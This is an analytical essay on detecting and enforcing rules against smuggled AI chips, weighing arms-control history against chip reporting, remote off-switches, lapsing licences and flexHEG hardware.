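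By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. They feared that if the weapon became public knowledge, Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own weapons, and countries elsewhere would be less willing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep quiet about the weapon.

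The United States treated South Korea's programme very differently in 1975. It alerted countries that might supply nuclear equipment, leaked information to newspapers, and threatened to withhold loans and $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. Exposure worked there alongside a threat that South Korea could not easily ignore, as the basic model would predict.

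The 13 cases show that American officials believed publicity could spread nuclear weapons and acted on this belief. Whether the officials were right remains unclear, because nobody knows what Egypt or West Germany would have done if the United States had announced Israel's weapon. Pakistan is a weak example, since the United States also had other reasons to protect it. But friendship alone does not explain the pattern, because Iraq and India were not American allies.

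With smuggled chips, pessimism is probably the greater danger. A cloud company that reads about hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips may conclude that its competitors are already cheating. The threat effect would matter more under a treaty that limited AI training. A government that learned of a rival's secret training run might start its own, especially if it saw no way to stop the rival. In the opening example, the host has already refused to cooperate, so the case for publicity depends heavily on what other countries and companies would do.

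Concealing violations can also encourage them. If governments know that the United States sometimes hides violations, they can't be reassured when it reports none, and may break the rule themselves because they wrongly suspect that others have. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to keep secrets, such as an international organisation, could reduce this problem. Location servers run by several governments would have the same effect, but the United States could no longer decide alone to keep a violation secret.

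### Why governments keep evidence secret

A government may want to expose a violation but stay silent to protect an informant or a satellite's capabilities. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that fear of revealing sources and methods often stops states from sharing intelligence about violations. President Kennedy took that risk in 1962 when he released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, the pictures considerably damaged American intelligence sources and methods. But if a government makes an accusation without giving the details, even its allies may doubt it.

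An international organisation can help if it can study the intelligence without passing it on. Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA became better at protecting the intelligence governments gave it, governments shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. This is some of the best evidence that a greater chance of detection can reduce violations. But the IAEA's board can refer a country to the Security Council, so the finding does not show whether detection deters violations when there is no prospect of a response. No comparable organisation exists to receive intelligence about chips.

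Signed chip reports need less secrecy than a spy's report, because the manufacturer has already told its customers that the chips can respond to challenges. A government could therefore learn about a smuggled shipment from an informant, time the chips' responses itself, and publish only those measurements. But a rule-setter that is still trying to find the rest of a shipment has good reason to delay publication, because publishing would show the operator which chips to disconnect.

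### Displacement to unwatched chips

Closer monitoring may only shift violations to unmonitored chips. A smuggler could buy older models without attestation, chips from a manufacturer with no location service, or used chips with their monitoring software removed. Such chips are plentiful at present, since NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers only about 0.5% of the chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

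Monitoring can still be useful when it causes displacement. Suppose, as before, that new chips are worth 100 to an operator, sanctions would cost it 400, and the chance of a response is 0.5. When the chance of detection is 0.2, the operator expects to lose 40 and gain 60 overall. Location checks raise the chance of detection to 0.8 and the expected loss to 160, which is more than the new chips are worth. If older, unwatched chips are worth 70 and still carry an expected loss of 40, the operator will switch to them and continue the violation, but its overall gain will fall by half, to 30.

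A rule-setter that looked only at monitored chips would miss this, because it would see violations fall to zero and conclude that the checks had worked perfectly. To measure displacement, it would need estimates of all smuggling, including of chips that never report. Black-market prices might also help. If smugglers paid more for an unmonitored chip than for a similar monitored one, that would suggest they feared the checks, and the price difference would roughly indicate how much. No published study has measured displacement for AI chips.

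American warnings to China about the war in Ukraine show how hard displacement is to identify. In February 2023 the United States said China was considering sending lethal aid to Russia. By March, the Pentagon had seen no sign of Chinese weapons on the battlefield. But Trachtenberg cites reports that Chinese companies shipped drone parts, body armour and enough gunpowder for at least 80 million rounds of ammunition. The warnings may have pushed China towards help that was easier to deny. However, some of these shipments began in 2022, before the warnings, so China may have preferred this kind of help from the start.

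How easily violators can switch to unmonitored chips depends on what they want to do. A small laboratory can make do with a few dozen older chips from several sellers. A company training a leading model needs thousands of fast chips that work well together, which would be harder to find outside the monitored supply. Displacement should therefore weaken monitoring less against the largest projects, which are also the most important to detect under a treaty on AI training.

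The unwatched chips will also lose value as they age, if manufacturers put location checks on all new chips. In the example, the operator no longer gains from using them once they are worth less than 40 to it. Chips made in China are an exception, because the United States can't require checks on them and they are improving. Under a treaty on AI training, they would be as useful for a forbidden project as any other chips, and detecting them would depend on evidence that China had agreed to provide or that others could gather from outside.

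## Does detection without a response do harm?

Sceptics of chip evidence can draw on an argument from 1961. In January of that year Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the debate about arms control at the time was about how to detect violations, such as secret nuclear tests. Iklé thought that a government planning to cheat would care more about what happened after discovery. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

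*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four possible consequences of a detected violation. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically. The injured country may also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or measures that go further.

Iklé expected world opinion to do little to punish a violator, because people forget quickly. The injured country may also not want to endanger a larger policy over a violation that has already happened. Threatening only to restore the old balance is a weak deterrent too. If cheating is worth 100 and the other side cancels the gain half the time, the violator gains 50 on average and can't end up worse off than before. Only a response that goes beyond restoration can make cheating a loss. Iklé thought this required a "double sacrifice"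 from the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, both of which many voters would oppose.

The argument is even stronger for smuggled chips, because other states can't restore the previous situation while the chips keep running. A tamper-evident chip keeps a trace of any attempt to open or alter it, but someone still has to see the trace and act on it. Technical studies mostly leave enforcement to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets it aside to focus on verification, and Koopmanschap and Barten assign penalties to an institution separate from the technical checks.

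### German rearmament between the wars

The history of the Versailles Treaty supports much of Iklé's argument. The treaty, in force from January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they wanted. But *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that a German liaison committee almost always gave away "surprise" inspections in advance.

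In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and had kept too much military equipment. Germany responded by proposing a security treaty, which became the Locarno Pact of 1925. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, although most of the violations continued.

That December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, told parliament about the evasions, including secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. Germany faced no consequences. The inspectors left the next month, and the League of Nations, which took over their task, did nothing. In March 1935 Hitler openly renounced the limits and announced an army of 500,000. Britain and France protested, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% of the size of Britain's.

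Britain and France knew about many German violations of the Treaty of Versailles but had reasons not to respond. The British government thought the treaty was too harsh and worried more about communism, while France was unwilling to act without Britain. The inspections had been more useful in the summer of 1920, when the Allies threatened to occupy German territory and Germany quickly met most of their demands. The findings stopped producing results once the Allies were no longer willing to enforce the treaty.

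### Does detection add anything if nobody punishes the violator?

A government can use evidence of a violation for more than punishment. Without the host's consent, it can revise its estimate of a rival's computing power, strengthen its own defences, close the supply route or stop keeping a promise that the other side has broken.

Suppose the United States sees a 25% chance that a rival is running a large secret AI project. If the project exists and the United States is unprepared, it will lose 100 units. Defences that prevent the whole loss cost 30. Without further evidence, the United States does better to go without them, because its expected loss of 25 is less than their cost. If it had reliable evidence of whether the project exists, it could buy the defences only when it needed them, and its expected cost would fall to 0.25 × 30, or 7.5. The evidence is therefore worth 17.5, even if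 nobody punishes the rival or stops any of its chips.

Detection is useful if the evidence would change a decision, even when no one can stop the violation. The evidence would be useless if no defence existed, or if the United States would buy one anyway.

Better evidence could change existing estimates a lot. If a tenth of the 3.36 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten list under smaller or unknown owners were in China, the estimate for China would be 30% higher. Replies from many chips could change such an estimate, though a single reply would barely affect it. A planner would mostly want to know how many chips a rival has, whereas a prosecutor might need to prove the location of only one.

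The Allies' mistake in 1936 shows why it matters to know how strong a violator is. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, everyone could see the violation, but Britain and France greatly overestimated German strength. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree military action would have succeeded quickly. Better evidence of how weak the German army was might have made a response more likely.

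Iraq's case shows the opposite danger. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared banned weapons but refused to account for them properly. This strengthened the American and British governments' belief that it still had large stockpiles, and they invaded in 2003. If a government stops its chips from reporting, others could likewise imagine a much larger project than it has. Evidence that the project could not be that large might then prevent an overreaction.

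### Does an unpunished violation weaken the rule?

In 1985 the Reagan administration told Congress that even minor Soviet violations could become precedents for more threatening ones if nobody addressed them. Roberts made a broader version of this argument about Iraq and North Korea in 2001. Other countries might explain away one failure to restore compliance as a special case, but two failures would suggest that arms control was a "paper tiger". States that had relied on a treaty for protection might then leave it, or stay in it and secretly develop weapons.

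Exposing a violation can do harm even though it doesn't cause the violation. A smuggler who escapes detection may still fear being caught and punished next time. If the rule-setter announces that it has caught another smuggler and then does nothing, the first one learns that there was little to fear.

But keeping violations quiet gives the rule limited protection, because secrecy mainly affects outsiders who might otherwise copy the violators. The buyers, brokers and shipping firms in a smuggling network already know that they are breaking the rule and that nobody has punished them. Hitler likewise knew, without press reports, that the Allies had tolerated earlier violations.

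A rule can also survive a violation that everyone knows about. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, after years of exposed violations. Roberts thought South Korea might take a new interest in nuclear weapons, but it did not build its own. It had an American security guarantee and strong reasons to stay within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treaty members often comply for their own reasons, and one unpunished violation doesn't remove those reasons. An export rule may be more fragile, because a company that obeys it can see a competitor profit from breaking it.

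The rule-setter can limit the damage by considering its response before making an accusation. Koch and colleagues advise the United States not to set "red lines" that it isn't prepared to enforce. If the United States isn't ready to impose sanctions over the thousand chips in the opening example, it can still use the replies privately to trace the supplier. That does less harm than threatening the host and not following through.

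### Does monitoring create false confidence?

When the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972, American officials thought the Soviets were very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar, because such a large building would be almost impossible to hide. The Soviets later built such a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. One of its two main buildings was to be about 80 metres tall, yet the United States took at least several months, and perhaps two years, to notice the construction.

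Officials can make the same mistake about chips if they misjudge how much their monitoring would catch. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a government is running a forbidden project, and their monitoring finds nothing. If the monitoring would catch such a project 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would catch a skilled state only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 18%. Officials who assume the 80% rate when the true rate is 10% will think they have nearly ruled out a project when they have learned very little.

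Treaty proposals may encourage this error. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focused more on controlling chips already under supervision than on finding hidden ones or keeping new ones from escaping supervision. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous projects come to need less computing power and so fit into smaller buildings. An agreement could therefore produce years of clean reports from supervised sites while the danger grew elsewhere.

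These are good reasons to report a monitoring system's blind spots along with its results, but weaker reasons to do without monitoring. Without it, officials would still form opinions about a rival's projects, but would base them on worse evidence. A better precaution is to test the system against people who are trying to defeat it. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered the creation of a permanent "Red Team" to work out how the Soviets might cheat on arms agreements. A similar team could try to hide a few hundred chips from the location servers, and officials could use the share the servers found in place of the assumed 80%. The test result would probably still overstate the share of a hostile state's hidden chips that the servers would find, because the state would have more money and could control the network.

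### Do the costs exceed the yield?

Joseph Hoefer argues in Tech Policy Press that the burden of chip tracking would fall mostly on companies that already obey the law. They would pay for unproven systems and deal with false alarms, while smugglers kept working through shell companies and third countries. He calls this "regulatory theater". He also warns that attackers could target a tracking system, since it would reveal where sensitive computers are. Hoefer would rather Congress strengthen the vetting of customers and the supervision of resellers and cloud companies.

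Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the location servers would cost up to $12.5 million a year. Lost sales could cost much more. NVIDIA's quarterly sales of the H20 fell by about $4.5 billion during 2025. If fear of tracking caused 1% of that fall, NVIDIA lost about $45 million in sales in a single quarter, enough to run the most expensive version of the server network for more than three years. Nobody knows how much of the fall that fear caused. Cancelling the checks now might not win the customers back, since China accused NVIDIA before the checks were in general use.

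Investigators also have limited time, and they may spend most of it on lawful chips that have gone silent, unless operators report broken chips and planned outages. When the host country keeps investigators out, they may be unable to settle any of these cases on site. They would then do better to focus on suppliers, whose records they can demand.

This is close to Hoefer's own preference, and chip evidence can support it. Once investigators locate a chip, they know which supplier's records to ask for, which should make customer vetting more effective. It is still unclear whether the gain is worth the money, because CSET's simulation compared timed replies with physical inspections but not with hiring more investigators to study invoices. The case for monitoring looks weakest where smuggling is rare and nobody would act on the results, and much stronger for large shipments to risky buyers,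 where one early warning could stop the next billion dollars' worth of chips.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar is one of the few illegal and valuable things that a government has given up when nobody could force it to. The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Such a defence needed large radars, which would take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

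The Soviet leaders seem to have reasoned much as Iklé had expected. Former Soviet officials say a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been expensive because of the permafrost. According to Russian accounts cited by Koch and colleagues, the leaders knew the cheaper site broke the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar. They went ahead because they thought the United States would treat the radar as a minor technical violation.

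The United States discovered the radar in July 1983 and demanded that the Soviets dismantle it. Their position changed slowly:

| Date | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| 1983 | The radar is for tracking objects in space, and nobody can judge it until it starts working |
| October 1985 | Construction will stop if the United States stops work on its radars in Greenland and Britain |
| 1988 | The Soviet Union will remove the equipment if both sides promise not to leave the ABM Treaty |
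| September 1988 | The site can become an international centre for peaceful space research |
| September 1989 | The Soviet Union will dismantle the radar without conditions |

The space-tracking story was never convincing, because the radar pointed towards the horizon instead of up at the sky. When the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989, he claimed that the political leadership had taken four years to learn the truth. But in November 1987 he had signed a secret memorandum that set out negotiating positions on the radar, including the offer to remove its equipment.

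Koch and colleagues give the United States most of the credit for the Soviet concession because it repeated its demand for six years. They give the rest to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military. Neither explanation is enough alone. The American demand hardly changed between 1983 and 1989, so it can't explain why the Soviets gave in when they did, and Gorbachev defended the radar for more than four years after taking power.

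The United States also did little to punish the Soviet Union for the radar. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of an unratified arms treaty, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. There is no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future arms agreements, yet nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. American allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were not much troubled by it.

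Exposure probably mattered because it kept the radar in dispute until a Soviet leader had reasons to settle the matter. If the United States had never found the radar, Gorbachev would have had little to gain by giving it up, and might have finished it. Older leaders might have finished it despite American complaints if they had stayed in power. Roberts found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. The Soviet Union did so after changing only its leader and his policies, which makes Krasnoyarsk somewhat more encouraging.

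The case also counts against the idea that an unpunished violation destroys a rule. The ABM Treaty lasted through the dispute and for more than a decade afterwards, until the United States left it in 2002 for unrelated reasons.

It would be harder to end a chip violation by exposing it. A radar can't move, and the United States could watch it for years without Soviet help, whereas an operator can disconnect a chip on the day of the accusation. Much of a chip's useful life would also be over in the six years the Soviets took to give in. By then, a new government that wanted better relations might hand over old chips it no longer needed.

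The new government might still use old evidence to prosecute smugglers or reveal who had supplied them. Under a treaty on AI training, the evidence might matter even longer, because a model can be copied to newer chips and remain in use after the old ones are scrapped. Someone would need to have kept the signed replies and the certificates and timing records needed to check them.

### When the rule-setter does not act

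The sceptics' case applies even when the host country isn't defiant, because the rule-setter may have good evidence and a lawful response available and still do nothing. The Heritage Foundation's Cold War paper *The Verification Issue* pointed to the long American argument over Krasnoyarsk as a reminder that detection does not guarantee a swift and firm response.

Part of the problem is that a government has several aims at once. In August 1988 the US Defense Department wanted to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States grounds to end the ABM Treaty. The State Department objected, and the government never made the declaration. The delay in listing Megaspeed, after NVIDIA reportedly contacted officials, suggests commercial interests can have a similar effect.

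Other countries may be even less willing to act. Roberts observes that governments in the Middle East showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and those in East Asia little interest in Iraq's, because the weapons did not threaten them. Some governments also find it more convenient to dispute US evidence than to join sanctions. Smuggled chips threaten most countries less directly than nuclear weapons do, so the United States should expect many governments to look for reasons not to act.

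Declining to respond can also be the right decision. If Reagan had kept his word and refused to sign the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union would have kept the missiles it agreed to destroy, and it might not have given up the radar any sooner. Likewise, a government that overlooks a few hundred smuggled chips to win a host's help against a much larger network may be using its evidence well. Unless the government explains its decision, outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from reluctance to act.

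Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States decide before it signs an agreement which violations are most likely and how it would respond to them. This would leave less to argue about later, although the officials who negotiated the ABM Treaty probably would not have ranked an illegal radar among the most likely violations. Regular reports to the legislature can also help. The Reagan administration began sending Congress reports on Soviet violations in 1984, and by 1988 a law required them. The reports didn't force the president to act, but they made the radar difficult to forget. The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to report to the Commerce Department, but the department could leave the evidence unused. If it also had to tell Congress about each confirmed diversion and how it had responded, a delay like the one over Megaspeed would be harder to hide.

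## Would a remedy built into the chip work better?

Every response considered so far requires a government to act after the violation, by listing a firm, refusing a sale or persuading an ally. A chip could instead stop working on its own. The neighbouring government in the opening example could still keep inspectors out, but the thousand chips it was protecting would no longer run.

Engineers have proposed three remedies that could be built into the chip: a remote off-switch, an operating licence that lapses unless someone renews it, and hardware that blocks forbidden work. They differ most in what happens when the host country cuts the chip's connection.

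### A remote off-switch

With a remote off-switch, an authoriser (the company, government or treaty body in charge of the remedy) sends the chip a signed shutdown command. The chip checks the signature and shuts down if it is valid.

An uncooperative host can block a remote shutdown signal by disconnecting the chip first. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no signal will reliably reach a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. Because the chip keeps running unless it receives a signal to stop, cutting off communication protects a violator as well as it would if the chip could only report violations.

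### A licence that lapses

An operating licence reverses the default, because the chip stops unless it hears from the authoriser. In Petrie's design, renewal has four steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner passes this random number to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser wants the chip to go on working, it signs a licence for that nonce.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount of computing to its allowance.
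4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

The host can't block this remedy by cutting the connection, since a disconnected chip uses up its allowance and stops working. The United States also needs neither an ally's vote nor a decision to impose sanctions. In the earlier example, smuggled chips were worth 100 to their operator. If that value comes evenly over four years and the chips stop after a month, the operator gets about 2, even if nobody punishes it.

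The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A smuggler who unplugs a chip to ship it would therefore need a new licence at the other end.

But licensing works only if the authoriser makes good decisions about when to grant a licence. The licensed buyer could secretly send chips abroad, keep requesting licences for them, and forward the licences by email. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function, which would close this gap. It would also create a problem for honest owners whose networks break. Petrie suggests that a data centre in this position could get its licences by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. The authoriser could not use timing to show that the chip was nearby with either method, so it would have to decide on other evidence.

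Shorter licences stop diverted chips sooner but leave lawful operators less time to repair a fault. If a licence lasts *T* days and the chip renews it every *R* days, a lawful chip can survive any outage shorter than *T* − *R* days, while a diverted chip can run for up to *T* days after its last renewal. With 30-day licences and weekly renewals, those figures are 23 days and 30 days.

Manufacturers could introduce a firmware version soonest. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licence as a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The chip could store several unused licences, which would protect it from interruptions but also let a smuggler take those licences along with the chip.

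Petrie's later design is harder to defeat. It scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which checks licences independently and controls some essential task, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100, but the manufacturer would have to include them from the start.

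A lapsed licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which the chip's performance falls to 1% of normal, so a thousand chips would do the work of about ten. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

Finer control may be possible. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, and found that restricting its access to its own memory slowed some AI tasks by up to 80%. The design was intended to contain dangerous AI models, and it assumes that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, but a hostile host would try to do so.

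### Hardware that refuses forbidden work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a chip do some kinds of work but not others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions passing in each direction and applies a set of rules. It might allow a company to run an existing model, for example, but block a training run above a treaty's limit.

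The AI chip and the guarantee processor would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its signing key and could ruin the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The rules would keep working offline. The guarantee processor could also block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update every three months or so, a slow version of the lapsing licence.

The rules can cover only what the device can measure. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. FlexHEG therefore works better for enforcing a limit on training than a ban on certain customers.

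FlexHEG is also the furthest from use. The original memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG, along with embedded off-switches and remote disabling, as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Nobody had published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

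### When the host can open the chip

A host that can't get a licence may try to alter the chip, and has as much time as it likes to do so. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that commercial security features usually aren't built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It recommends starting with firmware licences, then making chips tamper-evident and finally tamper-proof.

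If the host country won't allow inspections, a remedy built into the chip has to be tamper-proof, which is the hardest standard to meet. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, as it is for nuclear inspectors, but CNAS recommends it for places where occasional inspections are possible. CNAS expects on-chip mechanisms to need 18 months to four years of work, with physical security as the main technical challenge.

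One advantage of Petrie's main design is that its security blocks contain only a public key, while a chip that only reports holds a secret signing key that an attacker might extract. A laboratory could map every circuit in those blocks without learning how to issue licences.

The host would still look for a flaw common to all the blocks, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case.

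The protection doesn't have to be perfect to discourage smugglers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If unlocking a chip costs more than that, a smuggler would do better to buy one without a lock. A government that can't get other chips might pay much more to unlock one.

### Errors, attacks and lost buyers

NVIDIA argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust. An operating licence differs from Clipper because it doesn't require access to anyone's data and needn't be secret, but Clipper does show that a government can promote a badly flawed security design.

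How much damage a hacker could do depends on the design. Someone who stole the key to a remote off-switch could shut down every chip it controlled, while someone who stole a licensing key could issue unlimited licences, which would help smugglers but wouldn't stop anyone's chips. To cause a mass shutdown under a licensing design, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals until the licences ran out. Petrie's precautions include backups in several places and separate keys for different batches of chips.

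Several governments could share control of the licences, but the number of signatures required would determine who could keep the chips running or shut them down. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* governments, a thief has to steal *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If three of five must sign, a thief needs three keys and it takes three governments to stop the chips. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down. If one signature is enough, a single friendly government can keep a violator's chips running.

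Mistakes would also do more harm than they do with reporting. In the earlier example of 10,000 licensed chips, 490 lawful chips and 180 diverted ones were silent. Reporting would lead to 490 needless inquiries, while licensing would cut off those 490 lawful chips. Many of them would be broken or in storage, so their owners would lose little. The other owners would have a strong reason to fix their connections, so fewer lawful chips should go silent. But some shutdowns would interrupt real work. NVIDIA points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips, which would spare the scanners, but a shutdown could still interrupt software that a hospital runs in the cloud.

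Buyers would also have to consider deliberate shutdowns. If a buyer sees a 10% chance that a political dispute will stop its chips halfway through their useful life, the expected loss is 5% of their value. A rival's slightly slower chip could then be the better purchase. An army would discount the chips much more, because it might need them most during such a dispute. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disabling, since many states would not accept a foreign power's control over their computers. A host could ban chips that can be disabled remotely, and neither a licence nor a guarantee processor would affect the chips it already had.

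### Why build in a remedy anyway?

Aarne and Petrie argue for enforcement inside the chip because a system that only verifies compliance relies on outside pressure, and the people most likely to misuse chips are often the least likely to give in to it. CNAS likewise recommends operating licences for cases where the owner got the chip illegally or refuses a legally required check.

Buyers might accept such chips if the alternative were no chips. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise manufacturers better access to export markets if they build in specified security features. For example, officials could drop their usual refusal for lower-risk customers in China. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* similarly argues that better verification hardware could allow broader exports. A cloud company in Malaysia, which now needs an American licence for advanced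 chips, might prefer to buy a chip that can expire rather than risk having its licence application rejected.

A treaty could go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would permit several verification methods, including technology that lets an Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". It would also require operators to power chips off when the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about their use.

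Under these clauses, an accuser wouldn't have to prove what a chip had been doing while it wasn't reporting. A government that blocked verification would lose the use of its chips even if it had obeyed the treaty.

The voting rules could undo this. The Executive Council would begin with the United States and China, act only by consensus, and let either member veto the technical body's decisions. If disabling chips required a Council decision, China could veto the disabling of its own. Requiring a joint licence for chips to keep running would remove that protection, but it would also let either country shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. The disabling clause doesn't specify which arrangement would apply.

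The draft also doesn't rely on remote disabling at first, because Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around the security of current chips or decline a firmware update. They would start with inspectors on site and expect strong remote methods to take another two to five years. Until then, a host that expelled the inspectors could keep its chips running, and other countries would again have to rely on sanctions and similar pressure.

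### Report now, strengthen later?

A possible compromise is to sell chips that only report violations, then add a remedy later if reports prove insufficient. Buyers should accept report-only chips more easily, though the evidence on this is mixed.

Some companies accept monitoring in return for access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an American programme that since 2007 has let approved buyers receive certain sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment if they agree to monitoring. The programme first covered buyers in China. Customers also installed NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence while it was optional, but they could remove it. The requirement for foreign neoclouds is too new to show whether those companies will comply or buy elsewhere.

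The Chip Security Act won unanimous committee approval after its sponsors dropped the instruction to study kill switches. This suggests that a reporting requirement is easier to pass than a shutdown requirement, though other changes may have mattered too. The industry's trade group still opposed the bill, and China objected to tracking as well as shutdown. So a reporting chip may satisfy Congress and many cloud companies without satisfying the governments that matter most here. No country has yet had to choose between a chip that reports and one that expires.

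Strengthening a chip's remedy after the chip is sold is harder. If the operator has to agree to the new firmware, an uncooperative host will refuse it. If the authoriser can impose the change, the chip already has a hidden remedy, and a careful buyer will treat it as having an off-switch. Promising buyers that a chip will only report, while planning to add a shutdown later, would also seem to confirm China's accusation about backdoors.

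The rule-setter could avoid this by strengthening only new models. If a country's computing power doubles each year through purchases of new chips, the chips it has today will provide a quarter of the total in two years. But if the country stops buying American chips, its old ones will never get a remedy. According to FDD Action, the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act provides for a study of future improvements to the required mechanisms. The same text bars required mechanisms from affecting how chips work, so Congress would probably have to change the law before Commerce could require a remedy.

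An authoriser could also tell buyers about the remedy from the start but use it lightly at first. CNAS notes that manufacturers can install security features before they are used. The authoriser could begin with one-year licences, which lawful operators would rarely notice, and publish the conditions for shortening them, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors for 60 days. A host could still run diverted chips for up to a year after their last renewal, but it would know when they would stop. The promise to use the remedy only under those conditions would be more believable if several governments had to approve any change.

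For exports to countries with a high risk of diversion, this openly declared licence looks better than a reporting chip with a vague plan to strengthen it. A reporting chip makes more sense where buyers have good alternatives or where a mistaken shutdown could endanger people.

| Design | What the host can block | Harm of an error | Acceptability to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | The reports, by disconnecting the chip, which keeps running | A needless inquiry or a false accusation | Best of the four, though China objects to tracking |
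| Remote off-switch | The shutdown command, by disconnecting the chip | Lawful chips stop, and a stolen key could stop them all | Poor, since a foreign power could stop the chips at any moment |
| Lapsing licence | Nothing by disconnecting the chip; the host has to defeat its security | Lawful chips stop if renewals fail for too long | Poor where rivals sell similar chips, better where the alternative is no chips |
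| FlexHEG | No rules by disconnecting the chip; the host has to defeat the enclosure | The chip refuses lawful work, or a false tampering alarm ruins it | Unknown, but probably better if buyers help set the rules |
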